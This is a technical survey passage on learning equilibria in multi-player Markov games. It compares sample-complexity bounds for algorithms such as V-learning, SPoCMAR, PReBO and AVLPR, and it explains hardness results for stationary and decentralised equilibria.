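To keep the error at each step below about ε/H, the algorithm needs batches of size H²D²/ε² and AH²D²/ε² rounds at every state and step. Multiplying these together and by SH gives the bound, which is why it contains ε⁴. In the example with D = 5, the algorithm needs about 6 × 10¹⁴ transitions. The best earlier bound for the same model, by Shi and co-authors, is SH³D · A₁A₂⋯A_m/ε², or 5 × 10¹⁷ in this example. With ten actions per player, the new bound is smaller for eight or more players.

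The 1/ε⁴ growth may not be necessary. The known lower bound for this model grows only as 1/ε², but its proof does not cover algorithms that choose their queries adaptively. In a related model by Jiao and Li, the adversary replaces a fixed fraction of every transition distribution. Worst-case payoffs are then linear in the original probabilities, and the number of samples grows as 1/ε².

If every ρ_i is zero, the game is an ordinary Markov game and batches of size one suffice. Wang's algorithm then finds a CCE with SAH⁵/ε² transitions. This is relevant to the open question about Q-FTRL because the bound depends on the size of the largest action set instead of the sum of the sizes, though it has one more factor of H. If all players have the same number of actions, Wang's bound is smaller than Q-FTRL's when there are more than H players. In the example, both bounds are 10¹⁰, ten times the lower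 bound.

### The bounds side by side

In the table, ΠA_i is the product of the numbers of actions available to the players, and ΣA_i is their sum. The last column gives every bound in transitions for the example game, with D = 5 in the robust case.

| Algorithm | Access | Equilibrium | Bound | Output policy | Transitions in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value iteration, Liu and colleagues | Episodes, central controller | Nash, CE or CCE | H⁴S² ΠA_i/ε² episodes | Markov | 10²¹ |
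| V-learning, Jin and colleagues | Episodes | CCE | H⁵SA/ε² episodes | History-dependent, shared seed | 10¹¹ |
| V-learning, Song and colleagues | Episodes | CCE | H⁵SA/ε² episodes | History-dependent, shared seed | 10¹¹ |
| V-learning, Mao and Başar | Episodes | CCE | H⁶SA/ε² episodes | History-dependent, shared seed | 10¹² |
| V-learning, Jin and colleagues | Episodes | CE | H⁵SA²/ε² episodes | History-dependent, shared seed | 10¹² |
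| V-learning, Song and colleagues | Episodes | CE | H⁶SA²/ε² episodes | History-dependent, shared seed | 10¹³ |
| Stage-based V-learning, aggregative games | Episodes, observed aggregate | CCE | H⁵SA/ε² episodes | History-dependent, shared seed | 10¹¹ |
| Coordinate ascent, potential games | Episodes, players take turns | Nash | Φ_max H³S ΣA_i/ε³ episodes, for small ε | Markov, deterministic | 10¹⁴ |
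| Uniform sampling, Chen and colleagues | Simulator | Nash or CCE | H⁴S ΠA_i/ε² transitions | Markov | 10¹⁸ |
| Q-FTRL, Li and colleagues | Simulator | CCE | H⁴S ΣA_i/ε² transitions | Markov | 10¹⁰ |
| Batch sampling, Wang | Simulator | Robust CCE | SAH⁵D⁴/ε⁴ transitions | Markov | 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Lower bound | Episodes | CE or CCE | H³SA/ε² episodes | Any | 10⁹ |
| Lower bound | Simulator | CE or CCE | H⁴SA/ε² transitions | Any | 10⁹ |

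## Learning Markov policies, and games with many states

V-learning's output policy depends on the path the game has taken. One advantage of a Markov policy is that a player who considers deviating from it faces an ordinary Markov decision process. If the game is known, one backward pass computes the most this player could gain.

Backward induction finds a Markov CCE easily in a known game, because the values at step h + 1 are final before work on step h begins. Working backward is harder for players who don't know the game. They can collect data about a late state only if they know how to reach it, and reaching it depends on actions at earlier steps, which they have not learned yet.

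V-learning avoids this conflict by updating all the steps at once, and Q-FTRL avoids it by using a simulator. The value iteration of Liu and co-authors learns Markov policies from episodes, but the number of episodes it needs grows with the number of joint actions. Daskalakis and colleagues gave the first algorithm that learns a Markov CCE from episodes without this growth. Its policies still depend on the step, since finding a stationary CCE is computationally hard even in a known game.

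### SPoCMAR

The algorithm is called SPoCMAR, for "Stage-based Policy Cover for Multi-Agent Learning with Rmax". A policy cover is a stored set of policies that together reach every state the players know how to reach. Rmax is an older algorithm that treats unfamiliar states as though they gave the maximum reward.

SPoCMAR keeps a list of known pairs (h, s), each with a stored policy that reaches state s at step h reasonably often. The list is empty at first. Each stage works backward from h = H to h = 1, and does the following at each step h:

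1. Every player starts a fresh bandit algorithm at every state.
2. The players take each stored policy for step h in turn, and also the policy that chooses all actions uniformly at random. They play K episodes with each, following it for the first h − 1 steps and using their bandits at step h.
3. At a known pair, each player reports the loss (H − r − V_{h+1}(s′))/H to the bandit, as in V-learning. Afterwards, the player sets V_h(s) to the average of r + V_{h+1}(s′) over all visits.
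4. At an unknown pair, the loss is the same constant for every action, and V_h(s) is H + 1 − h, the most that anyone could earn.
5. The new policy at (h, s) plays each joint action as often as the players chose it during their visits to s.

After step 1 of the game, the players have a complete Markov policy. They play it for more episodes to estimate how often it reaches each state at each step. Any unknown state-step pair that the policy reaches with estimated probability at least p becomes known, and the algorithm stores the new policy for that pair. If there is no such pair, the algorithm stops and outputs the new policy. Otherwise, a new stage begins.

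The backward loop makes the output Markov. The values at step h + 1 stay fixed while the bandits at step h are learning, so plain averages and ordinary regret bounds are enough. The fresh bandits are needed because those values change from one stage to the next.

In the combination lock described earlier, the first stage's policy moves more or less at random and reaches the dead end and the first few states of the lock often enough for them to become known. In the second stage, the last known state of the lock has one action that leads to the dead end, which is worth 0, and one that leads to an unknown state with the maximum value. The bandit there learns to move forward, and the new policy reaches the unknown state in most episodes. Each stage therefore makes at least one more state of the lock known, so a 40-step lock takes at most about 40 stages. Random play would need about 10^12 episodes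 to open it once.

Storing the old policies matters because a new policy may no longer visit states that an earlier one did. Without the old policies, the next stage would have no data about those states.

### Why the stopping test works

When SPoCMAR stops, its estimates for unknown states are still far too high. The proof therefore introduces a second game, which is identical to the real one at known pairs. Once play reaches an unknown pair, every player receives a reward of 1 at that step and every later step.

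The output policy is an approximate CCE of this second game. At each known pair, the regret is at most ε/(8H) and the value estimates are accurate to within ε/(4H). Over H steps, the regret plus twice the estimation error is at most 5ε/8, so no player can gain more than that by deviating.

Daskalakis and colleagues use two facts to carry this over to the real game. First, no policy has a higher value in the real game than in the second one, so the second game does not underestimate the value of any deviation, even one that goes directly to unknown states. Second, the output policy has almost the same value in both games, because it rarely reaches an unknown pair. The estimated probability of reaching each unknown pair is below p, so the total probability at any step is below pS plus a small estimation error. With p = ε/(16SH²), the difference in value is at most 3ε/16, and the gap in the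 real game is below ε.

The same quantities determine the cost. Each known pair needs about J = H⁶A/ε² visits, ignoring logarithms. A stored policy may reach its pair in only about p of the episodes, so K has to be of order J/p, or H⁸SA/ε³. There are at most SH stages, each with H steps and up to S + 1 policies per step. Multiplying these together gives

H¹⁰S³A/ε³

episodes. (Some later papers quote H¹¹, but the theorem in the 2022 preprint has H¹⁰.) Two factors of 1/ε come from the accuracy required at each state, and the third comes from how rarely the players may reach it.

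In the running example with ten players, H = 10, S = 100, A = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula for SPoCMAR gives 10²⁰ episodes. Value iteration happens to need the same number here, but an eleventh player with ten actions would multiply its number by ten and leave SPoCMAR's unchanged. V-learning needs only 10¹⁰ episodes, so learning a Markov policy with SPoCMAR takes 10¹⁰ times as many.

SPoCMAR also needs more shared randomness than V-learning, where the players use a shared seed only to play the output policy. SPoCMAR's stored policies are correlated, and the players have to follow them during training. Each player records their own action at every visit to a state. The shared seed picks one past visit to the current state, and every player repeats the action they took then. The players do not have to communicate, because they all see the same states and so agree on which pairs are known.

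### Replaying policies

*Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (Cui, Zhang and Du, 2023) reduced the number of episodes needed to learn a Markov CCE to H⁶S²A/ε². *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) independently reached the same bound. Both use policy replay, which stores past policies and plays them again whenever the players need data.

Experience replay, the more common method, stores past data, which works poorly when the other players' strategies are changing. Suppose a player earns 1 for matching an opponent who used to play Left 90% of the time but now plays it 10% of the time. In the old data, Left earns 0.9 on average, but it now earns only 0.1. Policy replay avoids this problem because it uses the old policies only to reach a state, where all players then use their current strategies.

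SPoCMAR already replays policies in this sense, but it divides the pairs sharply into known and unknown. In the running example, p is about 6 × 10⁻⁷ and J is about 10⁹, so a state can count as known even if its stored policy reaches it only once in a million episodes. Visiting that state J times takes about 10¹⁵ episodes, but an error of 1 in its value would change the policy's value by only a millionth.

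PReBO, Cui and colleagues' algorithm for tabular games, has no such threshold. Each stage again works backward with fresh bandits, but the players draw a past policy at random for each episode instead of playing each past policy K times. They compute an upper and a lower value estimate for each state, using bonuses that shrink with more visits. Rarely visited states keep large bonuses but contribute little to the value at the start, as in the proof for V-learning. If the two estimates at the starting state differ by at most ε for every player, the algorithm outputs the current policy.

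Otherwise, the players repeat the current policy until the number of visits to some state at some step has roughly doubled. They then add the policy to the stored set, weighted by the number of times they played it, and begin a new stage. Each of the HS visit counts can double only a logarithmic number of times, so there are about HS stages, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The replayed data come to about H⁴SA/ε² episodes, and the players collect them anew for every step of every stage, which multiplies the number of episodes by H²S. In the running example, the total is 10¹³ episodes, which is ten million times fewer than for SPoCMAR and HS = 1,000 times more than for V-learning.

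Using a bandit algorithm with low swap regret, PReBO finds a Markov CE in H⁶S²A²/ε² episodes. It was the first algorithm to find one in a number of episodes that doesn't grow exponentially with the number of players. V-learning has the same extra factor of A.

### When the states are too many to list

The bounds so far all grow with S, which makes them useless for very large games. Cui and colleagues give the example of Go, whose board has up to 3³⁶¹ configurations, or about 10¹⁷². Function approximation replaces the table of values with a formula that has fewer unknowns. In the linear case, d known features φ describe each situation, and the estimated value is ⟨φ, θ⟩, the sum of the features, each multiplied by a learned weight in θ. Data from one state then improve the estimates at others too.

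Applying this to the joint Q-function, with features φ(s, a) that depend on the state and the joint action, brings back the curse of multiagents if the model must represent an arbitrary tabular game. It then needs a separate feature for every state and joint action, so its dimension is S · A₁A₂⋯A_m, or 10¹² in the running example.

Independent linear function approximation gives each player a model of their own action values only. Player i has features φ_i(s, a_i), and the assumption is that

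E[ r_i(s, a_i, o) + V_{h+1}(s′) ] = ⟨φ_i(s, a_i), θ⟩,

where the expectation is over the others' actions o and the next state. A table then needs only SA_i features, or 1,000 in the example. The weights θ depend on the other players' strategies and on the values at the next step, so the players have to learn them again when either changes. Policy replay provides the fresh data.

The number of features can be much smaller than the number of states or actions. If groups of states are interchangeable, each player needs one feature per group and action. In a congestion game, a player chooses a set of roads, and the reward from each road depends on how many players use it. With 20 roads, there may be over a million possible sets. But once the other players' strategies are fixed, each road has a fixed expected reward, and the expected reward of a set is the sum over its roads, so 20 features are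 enough.

### Two algorithms for linear games

V-learning works poorly in games with many states, because it runs a separate bandit algorithm at each state and these algorithms cannot share what they learn. A single adversarial bandit algorithm for all states would need strong guarantees, and whether one exists is largely an open problem. Cui and colleagues avoid this problem with their algorithm PReFI. All the players run it, so they are not really adversaries, and the others can hold their strategies fixed while one player collects data.

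In each round at step h, the players replay past policies to reach that step. Player i then acts as in the replayed policy, while the others use their current strategies. Player i fits θ to the results by least squares and adds a bonus, which is large for features the data cover poorly. This gives an estimate for every action at every state, so a full-information rule such as exponential weights can update the strategies. When the game reaches a state, the players can compute the strategy there from the fitted weights, without listing all the states.

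The drawback is that learning a Markov CCE takes about 1/ε² rounds of about 1/ε² episodes each, so the total number of episodes is proportional to 1/ε⁴.

Wang and colleagues give an algorithm that needs only about 1/ε² episodes. Their basic version, VLPR, relearns its policy in every iteration using data from all the policies so far. It runs T = 1/ε² iterations of up to T episodes each, so it also uses up to 1/ε⁴ episodes. The accelerated version, AVLPR, relearns only when the replayed data have changed substantially, which happens about log T times, and this brings the total down to about 1/ε².

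The two papers also differ in which policies the linear formula must hold for. Wang and colleagues require it to hold when the other players use linear argmax policies, which choose the action with the highest score under some linear function of the features. Their learner stays within this class by adding random noise to its weights and choosing the action that scores highest under the noisy weights. Cui and colleagues require the formula to hold, at least approximately, for whatever policies their algorithm has to evaluate. These are generally more complicated than linear argmax policies, and it is harder to tell in advance whether a game meets the condition.

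Wang and colleagues warn that requiring the formula for all Markov policies, though simpler, would make the game "essentially tabular". To see why, suppose the others change their behaviour at a single state s, and this affects player i's action values there. The change in these values is the difference of two linear functions of player i's features, so it is also linear, and it is zero at every state except s. Such changes at different states are linearly independent, so if the features have dimension d, the others' choices can affect player i in at most d states at each step. Linear argmax policies avoid this problem when groups of states share the same features, because they must treat all the states in a group alike.

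| | PReFI, Cui and colleagues | AVLPR, Wang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear formula must hold for | Policies the algorithm evaluates | Linear argmax policies |
| Episodes for a Markov CCE | m⁴H¹⁰d⁴ log A/ε⁴ | m²H⁶d⁴A⁵/ε² |
| Episodes for a Markov CE | m⁴H¹⁰d⁴A log A/ε⁴ | No result |
| Error ν in the linear model | Gap grows to ε + 4ν | Not covered |

Which CCE bound is lower depends on the parameters. With m = H = 10 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring logarithms, AVLPR's is lower if each player has fewer than about 40 actions. Neither bound depends on the number of states, but both are very large. For d = 10 and A = 10, AVLPR's is 10¹⁹ episodes and PReFI's is 10²². If d = SA = 1,000, so that the features only reproduce a table, AVLPR's bound rises to 10²⁷, compared with 10¹³ for the tabular algorithms.

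Training in both cases requires a shared seed and a little communication. The players have different features, so one may need a policy update when the others do not, and has to tell them. In PReFI this takes a few bits per stage.

Cui and colleagues also extend the coordinate-ascent method for potential games to linear features. In a congestion game with m drivers and F roads, it finds an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium in m²F²/ε³ episodes. The best earlier decentralised method needed m¹²F⁶/ε⁶. With ten drivers, 20 roads and ε = 0.1, that is 4 × 10⁷ episodes, compared with about 6 × 10²⁵ for the earlier method.

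For nonlinear models, Wang and colleagues give an algorithm with a weaker guarantee. Each player chooses from a fixed class of Markov policies, and the result is an equilibrium only against deviations to other policies in that class. The algorithm covers games with continuous states and actions, such as those with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards. Even if the class contains every Markov policy, a player who remembers the history may still gain by deviating, as in the earlier example with Safe, Left and Right. In one of their examples, this gain is at least H/4.

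### Later bounds

Two papers from early 2024 address the weak points of these results, PReFI's dependence on ε and AVLPR's dependence on A. One is *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (2024). In *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, Gai and Shi (2026) credit it with the optimal dependence on the number of actions.

The other, *RL in Markov Games with Independent Function Approximation* (Zeng, 2024), assumes that the players can return to any state they have visited and sample from it again. This is more than ordinary episodes allow but less than a full simulator. Its algorithm, Lin-Confident-FTRL, finds a CCE at the optimal rate of 1/ε² without a factor of A. The number of samples still depends on the number of states, but only logarithmically.

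### Robust games with linear features

Gai and Shi combine linear features with the robust Markov games described earlier. Their model first averages the transition probabilities over the other players' actions, and the adversary then moves up to a fraction σ_i of the total probability, rather than acting on each joint action separately. In the earlier example with two next states worth 0 and 1, the worst-case value is then 0 instead of 1/4, so averaging first is correct in this model.

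With a simulator, the algorithm finds a robust CCE using H⁹d³/ε⁴ samples, regardless of the number of states. By a standard result, at most d(d + 1)/2 state-action pairs (55 for d = 10) are enough to estimate the linear model well everywhere. The algorithm runs H⁴/ε² rounds at each step and draws about H⁴d³/ε² samples from these pairs in each round. The batches must be large because worst-case values are not linear in the transition probabilities, so errors from different rounds do not cancel as they do in ordinary games.

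Learning from episodes is harder, because events that matter in the worst case may never occur in the normal environment. Even with one player, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret goes to zero in every such problem. Gai and Shi therefore let the players train in perturbed environments too, as engineers do when they prepare robots for the real world. Given value estimates, the perturbed environment returns the worst possible transitions for them. The players use these transitions for the first h − 1 steps, with past policies and pessimistic value estimates, then switch to the normal environment at step h. The transition at step h follows the linear model, so the players can use it to fit the weights.

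The regret over T rounds is of order dAH²√T, so the average regret falls below ε after about d²A²H⁴/ε² rounds. Each round collects many batches of data, so the number of episodes is larger than the number of rounds.

Both results assume that the normal environment's rewards and transitions are linear in each player's features under every joint policy. By the counting argument above, the other players' choices can then affect a given player in at most d states at each step. So even if the state space is infinite, the players can interact strategically in only a small part of it. The results would cover more games if the proofs needed linearity only for the policies the algorithms use, as in the two papers from 2023.

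## Hardness of stationary equilibria and of learning without a shared seed

In a game that never ends, the simplest kind of equilibrium is stationary, meaning the players use the same distribution over joint actions every time they return to a state. Shapley's equilibria have this form, and a single player always has an optimal stationary policy that is easy to compute. With several players, every discounted game still has a stationary CCE, but finding one is PPAD-hard.

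Backward induction does not help because there is no last step to start from. The value of a state depends on what the players will do on later visits to the same state, so the policies and values at all states must be found together. V-learning and SPoCMAR avoid this difficulty by using policies that depend on the step number.

### Circuits made of states

Daskalakis and colleagues proved the hardness result for two-player turn-based games with a discount factor of 1/2. In a turn-based game, only one player's action at each state affects the rewards and the next state. Stationary CCEs and stationary Nash equilibria coincide in these games because the players draw a new joint action at every visit to a state, and only one player's part of it matters. Drawing the players' actions independently therefore changes neither the values nor what a player can gain by deviating.

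It remains to show that finding a Nash equilibrium of a turn-based game is hard. The proof starts from a generalised circuit, in which every node holds a number between 0 and 1 and every gate restricts the number at its output node:

- A constant gate sets its output to 0 or 1.
- A sum gate sets its output to ξx + ζy, cut off at 0 and 1, where x and y are the input values and ξ and ζ are constants.
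- A comparison gate outputs 1 if x is clearly smaller than y and 0 if x is clearly larger. If they are nearly equal, any output is allowed.

Outputs can feed back into earlier gates, so evaluating the nodes one after another may be impossible. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that some assignment approximately satisfies every gate, but Rubinstein proved that finding one is PPAD-hard, even when each gate is allowed a small constant error.

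To turn a circuit into a game, Daskalakis and colleagues make each node a state where one player, here called the node player, chooses 0 or 1. A node's value is the probability that the node player chooses 1 there. Each sum or comparison gate also has a helper state, where the second player, the helper player, makes a choice.

In a comparison gate, the helper player chooses whether to move to node x or node y, and earns a reward there if the node player plays 1. The helper player therefore prefers the node with the larger value. At the output node, action 0 ends the game and action 1 leads to the helper state, where the node player gains if the helper player chooses y and loses the same amount if the helper player chooses x. So the node player plays 1 at the output node when y is larger and 0 when x is larger, as the gate requires.

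The sum gate works like a game of matching pennies. Suppose the output z should be the average of x = 0.2 and y = 0.6. The helper player has two options. One moves to x or y with equal probability and earns 0.4 on average, and the other moves to z and earns the value of z. At z, the node player can end the game by playing 1 or visit the helper state by playing 0. The node player gains from the visit only if the helper player then moves to z.

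Only z = 0.4 is consistent. If z were 0.5, the helper player would always move to z, so the node player would always want to visit the helper state, which would force z to be 0. If z were 0.3, the helper player would never move to z, so the node player would stay away, which would force z to be 1.

These calculations ignore rewards more than one step ahead, which is safe if the discount factor is small enough. A game with a discount factor of 1/2 can simulate a smaller discount factor by ending with a fixed probability after each step.

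An approximate equilibrium can also put a little probability on bad actions, which would disturb the gates. Daskalakis and colleagues remove the worst actions and rescale the remaining probabilities. If the original policy is a perfect ε-approximate equilibrium, every action the new policy uses is within 6√(ε/(1−γ)) of the best.

The construction would now be complete if every state had its own player. With only two players, gates can conflict, because the output of one gate is often the input of another, and the two gates may require different rewards for the helper player at that node. For example, a gate that copies its input with ξ = 1 needs a reward at the input twice as large as at the output, which is impossible all the way around a loop of such gates. Writing the copy as x/2 + x/2 fixes this case, because that gate needs equal rewards at its input and output. Daskalakis and colleagues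 show how to rewrite any circuit so that each node needs only one reward.

Computing a stationary perfect CCE, which must satisfy the equilibrium condition from every state, is PPAD-hard at some constant accuracy c. If the condition only has to hold on average over a random starting state, play may be bad at a few states. With S equally likely starting states, an average gap of c/S still limits the gap at each state to c, so the problem remains PPAD-hard at average accuracy c/S. At constant average accuracy, some gates in the reduction may fail, and the problem is PPAD-hard if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture holds.

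### One player controls all transitions

Correlation doesn't matter in turn-based games, so the proof doesn't show whether games in which it does matter are easier. In July 2026, Farina and colleagues proved that computing a stationary CCE is also PPAD-hard in single-controller games, where every player can affect the rewards but only one player's actions affect the next state. The result holds for two players with two actions each and any fixed discount factor of at least 1/16, under accuracy conditions similar to those for turn-based games.

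An earlier algorithm efficiently finds a stationary Nash equilibrium in any single-controller game where the players' marginal strategies in every CCE form a Nash equilibrium. A hard single-controller game must therefore have a CCE whose marginal strategies do not form a Nash equilibrium, so the hardness proof could not rely on CCEs and Nash equilibria coinciding.

The proof encodes the Pure-Circuit problem, in which each node has the value 0, 1 or undecided. Besides NOT and OR gates, the problem has PURIFY gates with one input and two outputs. Both outputs copy the input if it is 0 or 1. If the input is undecided, at least one output must still be 0 or 1. Each node is again a state, and its value comes from how often the player who does not control the transitions plays 1.

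This player earns 1 for matching the controller's action and 0 otherwise. If the controller plays 1 with probability 0.95, this player could earn 0.95 by always playing 1. In a CCE the two actions must therefore match at least 95% of the time, up to the approximation error, so this player plays 1 at least about 90% of the time. This player thus copies any action that the controller plays nearly all the time. But if the controller plays each action half the time, correlation can make the actions match in every round. The CCE condition allows this correlation because no deviation can earn more than 1/2.

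The proof therefore has to make the controller's action nearly certain where a gate requires it. In the version for perfect CCEs, the controller's immediate reward depends only on the other player's action, so the controller's own action affects its payoff only through the next state. If one action is clearly better, the controller must choose it almost always.

In a simplified NOT gate, for example, the controller's action 0 leads to the input node and action 1 leads to an absorbing state with an intermediate value. The controller earns more at the input node than in the absorbing state if the other player plays 1 there, and less if the other player plays 0, so the controller chooses the opposite action to the other player's.

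The problem is hard only if both players can affect rewards. If the controller's actions don't affect rewards, the other players can play a CCE of the one-shot game at each state, and the controller then solves an ordinary Markov decision process.

Farina and colleagues also tried to find an efficient algorithm by extending Hart and Schmeidler's proof that one-shot games have correlated equilibria, which uses linear-programming duality instead of Brouwer's theorem. The attempt failed because the conditions for a stationary CCE link different states. If a suitable contraction argument had worked, it would have implied the surprising result that every PPAD problem also belongs to PLS, a class of problems that local search can solve.

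Single-controller games become tractable with a richer class of policies, in which the players use a shared seed once, before play begins, to draw a stationary policy for each player, and then follow these policies throughout. Only the controller's policy determines how much time the players spend in each state, and the controller's total reward is linear in these times. When these times are fixed, the reward of every other player is linear in that player's own policy. Every player can therefore run an efficient regret-minimising algorithm, and the mixture of their past policies is an equilibrium against deviations to stationary policies.

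The mixture is not a stationary Markov CCE. As in the earlier example with Safe, Left and Right, a player who learns from the history may still gain by deviating.

### Low regret during training

V-learning's guarantee applies to a policy that the players assemble after training and can play only with a shared seed. A simpler approach would keep each player's regret over complete policies low during training. The uniform mixture of the players' past policies would then be a CCE, and the players would earn good rewards while learning.

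Foster and colleagues point out that sublinear regret is easy to achieve if the players can use a shared seed during play. The players can run V-learning for T^(2/3) episodes and play its output policy for the rest. That policy's gap is of order T^(−1/3), so the total regret is of order T^(2/3). The difficult case is independent learning, where the players have no shared seed, cannot communicate, and each see only their own feedback.

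### Regret against arbitrary opponents

In a one-shot game, a player can achieve low regret whatever the others do. In a Markov game, this can take exponentially many episodes. Erez and colleagues cite a lower bound by Tian and co-authors (2021) and by Liu, Wang and Jin (2022). It says that in a zero-sum game with unknown transitions, an opponent who uses only Markov policies can force regret of order

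min{ √(2^H · T), T }.

Average regret therefore need not fall until T exceeds 2^H, which is about 10¹² for H = 40.

A variant of the combination lock shows how this can happen. Suppose only one secret sequence of H left-or-right choices leads to a reward. In the original lock, the states reveal the learner's progress, so the learner can find the sequence one step at a time. Now let each step have two states, A and B. Before each episode, the opponent secretly and randomly decides, for every step, which state means "on track" and which means "off track". The learner sees A or B with equal probability whatever they do, so only the final reward is informative, and finding the sequence takes about 2^H guesses. A fixed policy that plays the right sequence would have earned the reward in every episode.

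The task is easier if opponents reveal their policies after each episode. Algorithms for this setting have low regret against a chosen class of policies, but they must keep a weight for every policy in the class, which is impractical even for the deterministic Markov policies of a small game. If the class contains all history-dependent policies, the number of episodes needed for their regret guarantee also grows exponentially with H.

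Another way to make progress is to compare the learner with a weaker benchmark. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, study two-player games where the learner never sees the opponent's actions. Let ν^k be the opponent's Markov policy in episode k. With losses ℓ instead of rewards, the benchmark is

V_h(s) = min over x, max over k of E[ ℓ_h(s, a, b) + V_{h+1}(s′) ],

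where the learner's action a comes from the strategy x and the opponent's action b from ν^k_h(· | s). This is the loss the learner could guarantee against an opponent who may choose, separately at each state, any strategy they used there in some episode. If the opponent never changes policy, the benchmark is the loss of the best response, and the regret is ordinary external regret.

In the lock with scrambled states, an opponent who can decide what A and B mean after seeing the state can always declare the learner off track. The benchmark therefore includes no reward, and any learner meets it.

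Earlier algorithms based on V-learning had regret of order K^(2/3) against this benchmark or a weaker one, because their value estimates lag behind changes in the opponent's play. Suppose a state at step 2 has loss 0 in the first 990,000 of a million episodes and loss 1 in the last 10,000. A running average of these losses reaches only 0.01 by the end, so the learner at step 1 estimates a total loss of at most 100 over the last 10,000 episodes, when the true total is 10,000. Restarting the average more often reduces the lag but leaves less data for distinguishing good actions from bad ones. Liu and colleagues proved that an earlier algorithm with fixed restart settings cannot avoid regret of order K^(2/3).

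Their new algorithm achieves regret of order H^(3/2) · S · √(AK), up to logarithmic factors, against any opponent. It keeps a list of candidate tables, each predicting the future loss from every state, and learns a separate strategy for each candidate at each state. It then mixes these strategies using state-dependent weights chosen to keep the local loss estimates consistent with the loss of the whole episode.

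However, the list can contain (HK + 1)^S candidates, where S is the total number of states across all steps. With 5 states at each of 4 steps and 1,000 episodes, that is about 10⁷² candidates. Whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the same regret is an open problem.

### When all players use the same algorithm

To learn a CCE, players need low regret only against others who run the same algorithm, not against arbitrary opponents who might deliberately scramble the states. Foster and colleagues proved that achieving low regret is hard even in this setting.

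Their theorems show that computing a sparse CCE is hard by any method, even for a central computer that controls all the players. A sparse CCE is a uniform mixture of T product policies that is an ε-approximate CCE against all history-dependent deviations. If independent learners all have average regret of at most ε after T episodes, the policies they played form a sparse CCE. Here n is the largest of the numbers of states, steps, actions per player and bits needed to write a single reward or probability. Total rewards lie between −1 and 1.

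| Players | Policies in the mixture | Range of T covered | What the theorem says |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Markov | T < exp(ε²√n/32) | No polynomial-time algorithm unless PPAD = P |
| 3 | History-dependent, computable by small circuits | T < exp(ε²n/16) | No polynomial-time algorithm unless PPAD problems have randomised polynomial-time algorithms |
| m + 1 | Any product policies | T < exp(cm), for a constant c | At least 2^Ω(m) simulator queries, whatever the computing time |

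The first two results hold even if the players know the game. They apply when T is polynomial in n and the accuracy shrinks like a small power of 1/n. The third result is for an unknown game whose size parameter n is polynomial in m, with an accuracy of order 1/m.

To prove the two-player result, Foster and colleagues have the players repeat a one-shot game with a hard-to-find Nash equilibrium H times per episode. The state records the previous joint action. Suppose someone has found a sparse CCE of this repeated game. A deviating player does not know which of the T policies the seed has drawn, but can predict the opponent's next action by averaging over the policies, weighting each by how well it fits the opponent's past actions. After roughly (log T)/ε² steps, these predictions are almost as good as if the player knew the policy, and the player can then respond optimally in each repetition.

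Since the mixture is a CCE, this deviation gains almost nothing for either player. At some step and state, one of the T policies must therefore prescribe an approximate Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. An algorithm can find it quickly by checking all HST combinations of step, state and policy. The argument works only if log T is small compared with H, because otherwise the episode ends before the deviating player has learned enough.

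History-dependent policies complicate the hardness proof, because the other players could detect a deviation and punish it. Foster and colleagues solve this by adding a player, the kibitzer, who names one of the other players and suggests an action. The kibitzer earns whatever that player would gain by switching to the suggested action, and that player loses the same amount. The others cannot punish the kibitzer, because it can always find a suggestion worth at least 0. Hardness remains an open question for two players with history-dependent policies.

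### Why V-learning escapes

V-learning runs in polynomial time, and its players use product Markov policies during training. The two-player theorem therefore implies that, unless PPAD = P, V-learning cannot guarantee low regret for every player during training.

The output policy is a CCE but not a sparse one, because the players draw a new past visit at every step and each pattern of draws gives a different product policy. Foster and colleagues bound the number of product policies in the mixture by K^(KHS+1), which is 5³¹, or about 5 × 10²¹, for the earlier example with five training episodes, two steps and three states. Such a mixture still has a short description because the nested draws generate it.

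Players might in principle reach a CCE without a shared seed by a method that does not have low regret, but Foster and colleagues note that regret minimisation is the only known approach to fully decentralised learning, even in one-shot games.

### Low regret against Markov deviations

The algorithm of Erez and colleagues avoids the hardness results by asking for less. Its players need no shared seed or communication, and each has swap regret of order

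m · H³ · √S · A² · T^(3/4),

up to logarithmic factors, over T episodes. The deviations may depend only on the current state and recommended action, all players must use the algorithm, and every player needs full-information feedback. The bound also requires T to be at least 16m⁴H⁴S²A⁸, which is about 4.2 million even with two players, steps, states and actions.

The main difficulty is that the players' regrets at different states do not simply add up. Let q_t(s) be the probability that a deviating player reaches state s when the others play as they did in episode t. The total gain from the deviation is then

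Σ_t Σ_s q_t(s) · [ payoff of the deviation at s − payoff of the player's own strategy at s ].

The learner at s therefore needs low regret under weights q_t(s) that it does not know and that change as the other players learn. Follow-the-regularised-leader can fail at this. Suppose action 1 is better in the first half of the episodes and action 2 in the second half, and the deviation reaches s only in the second half. A learner that adds up all past payoffs plays mostly action 1 until almost the end, so its weighted regret grows linearly in T.

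Erez and colleagues instead use optimistic mirror descent and keep every action's probability above a small floor, so the learner can switch actions quickly. Its regret depends on how much the weights change, which depends on how much the other players' strategies change. Those strategies change little because every player uses the same algorithm.

If the players observe only the losses along their own path, they can keep their policies fixed for a block of episodes and estimate the expected payoffs. The regret is then of order T^(8/9), but only if every joint Markov policy reaches every state with at least a fixed positive probability. The combination lock violates this assumption, because a player who immediately enters the dead end never reaches the later states.

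### History-dependent deviations without a seed

Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, extended this approach to history-dependent deviations. (They describe the result of Erez and colleagues as limited to games where players do not affect each other's transitions, but the T^(3/4) bound has no such restriction. In that special case, Erez and colleagues prove a much smaller bound of order log T.) If all players observe exact payoffs and use the new algorithm for T episodes, the uniform mixture of their policies is a CCE with a gap of order

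T^(−3/(3H+1)).

For H = 1 this is T^(−3/4), and the rate gets much worse as H grows.

| Steps H | Gap after T episodes | Factor in T needed to reduce the gap tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | T^(−3/4) | 22 |
| 2 | T^(−3/7) | 215 |
| 5 | T^(−3/16) | 215,000 |
| 10 | T^(−3/31) | 2 × 10¹⁰ |

The constants are also large. In a two-step game with two players and two actions each, the theorem guarantees a gap below 0.1 only after more than 100 million episodes, even with the best step size.

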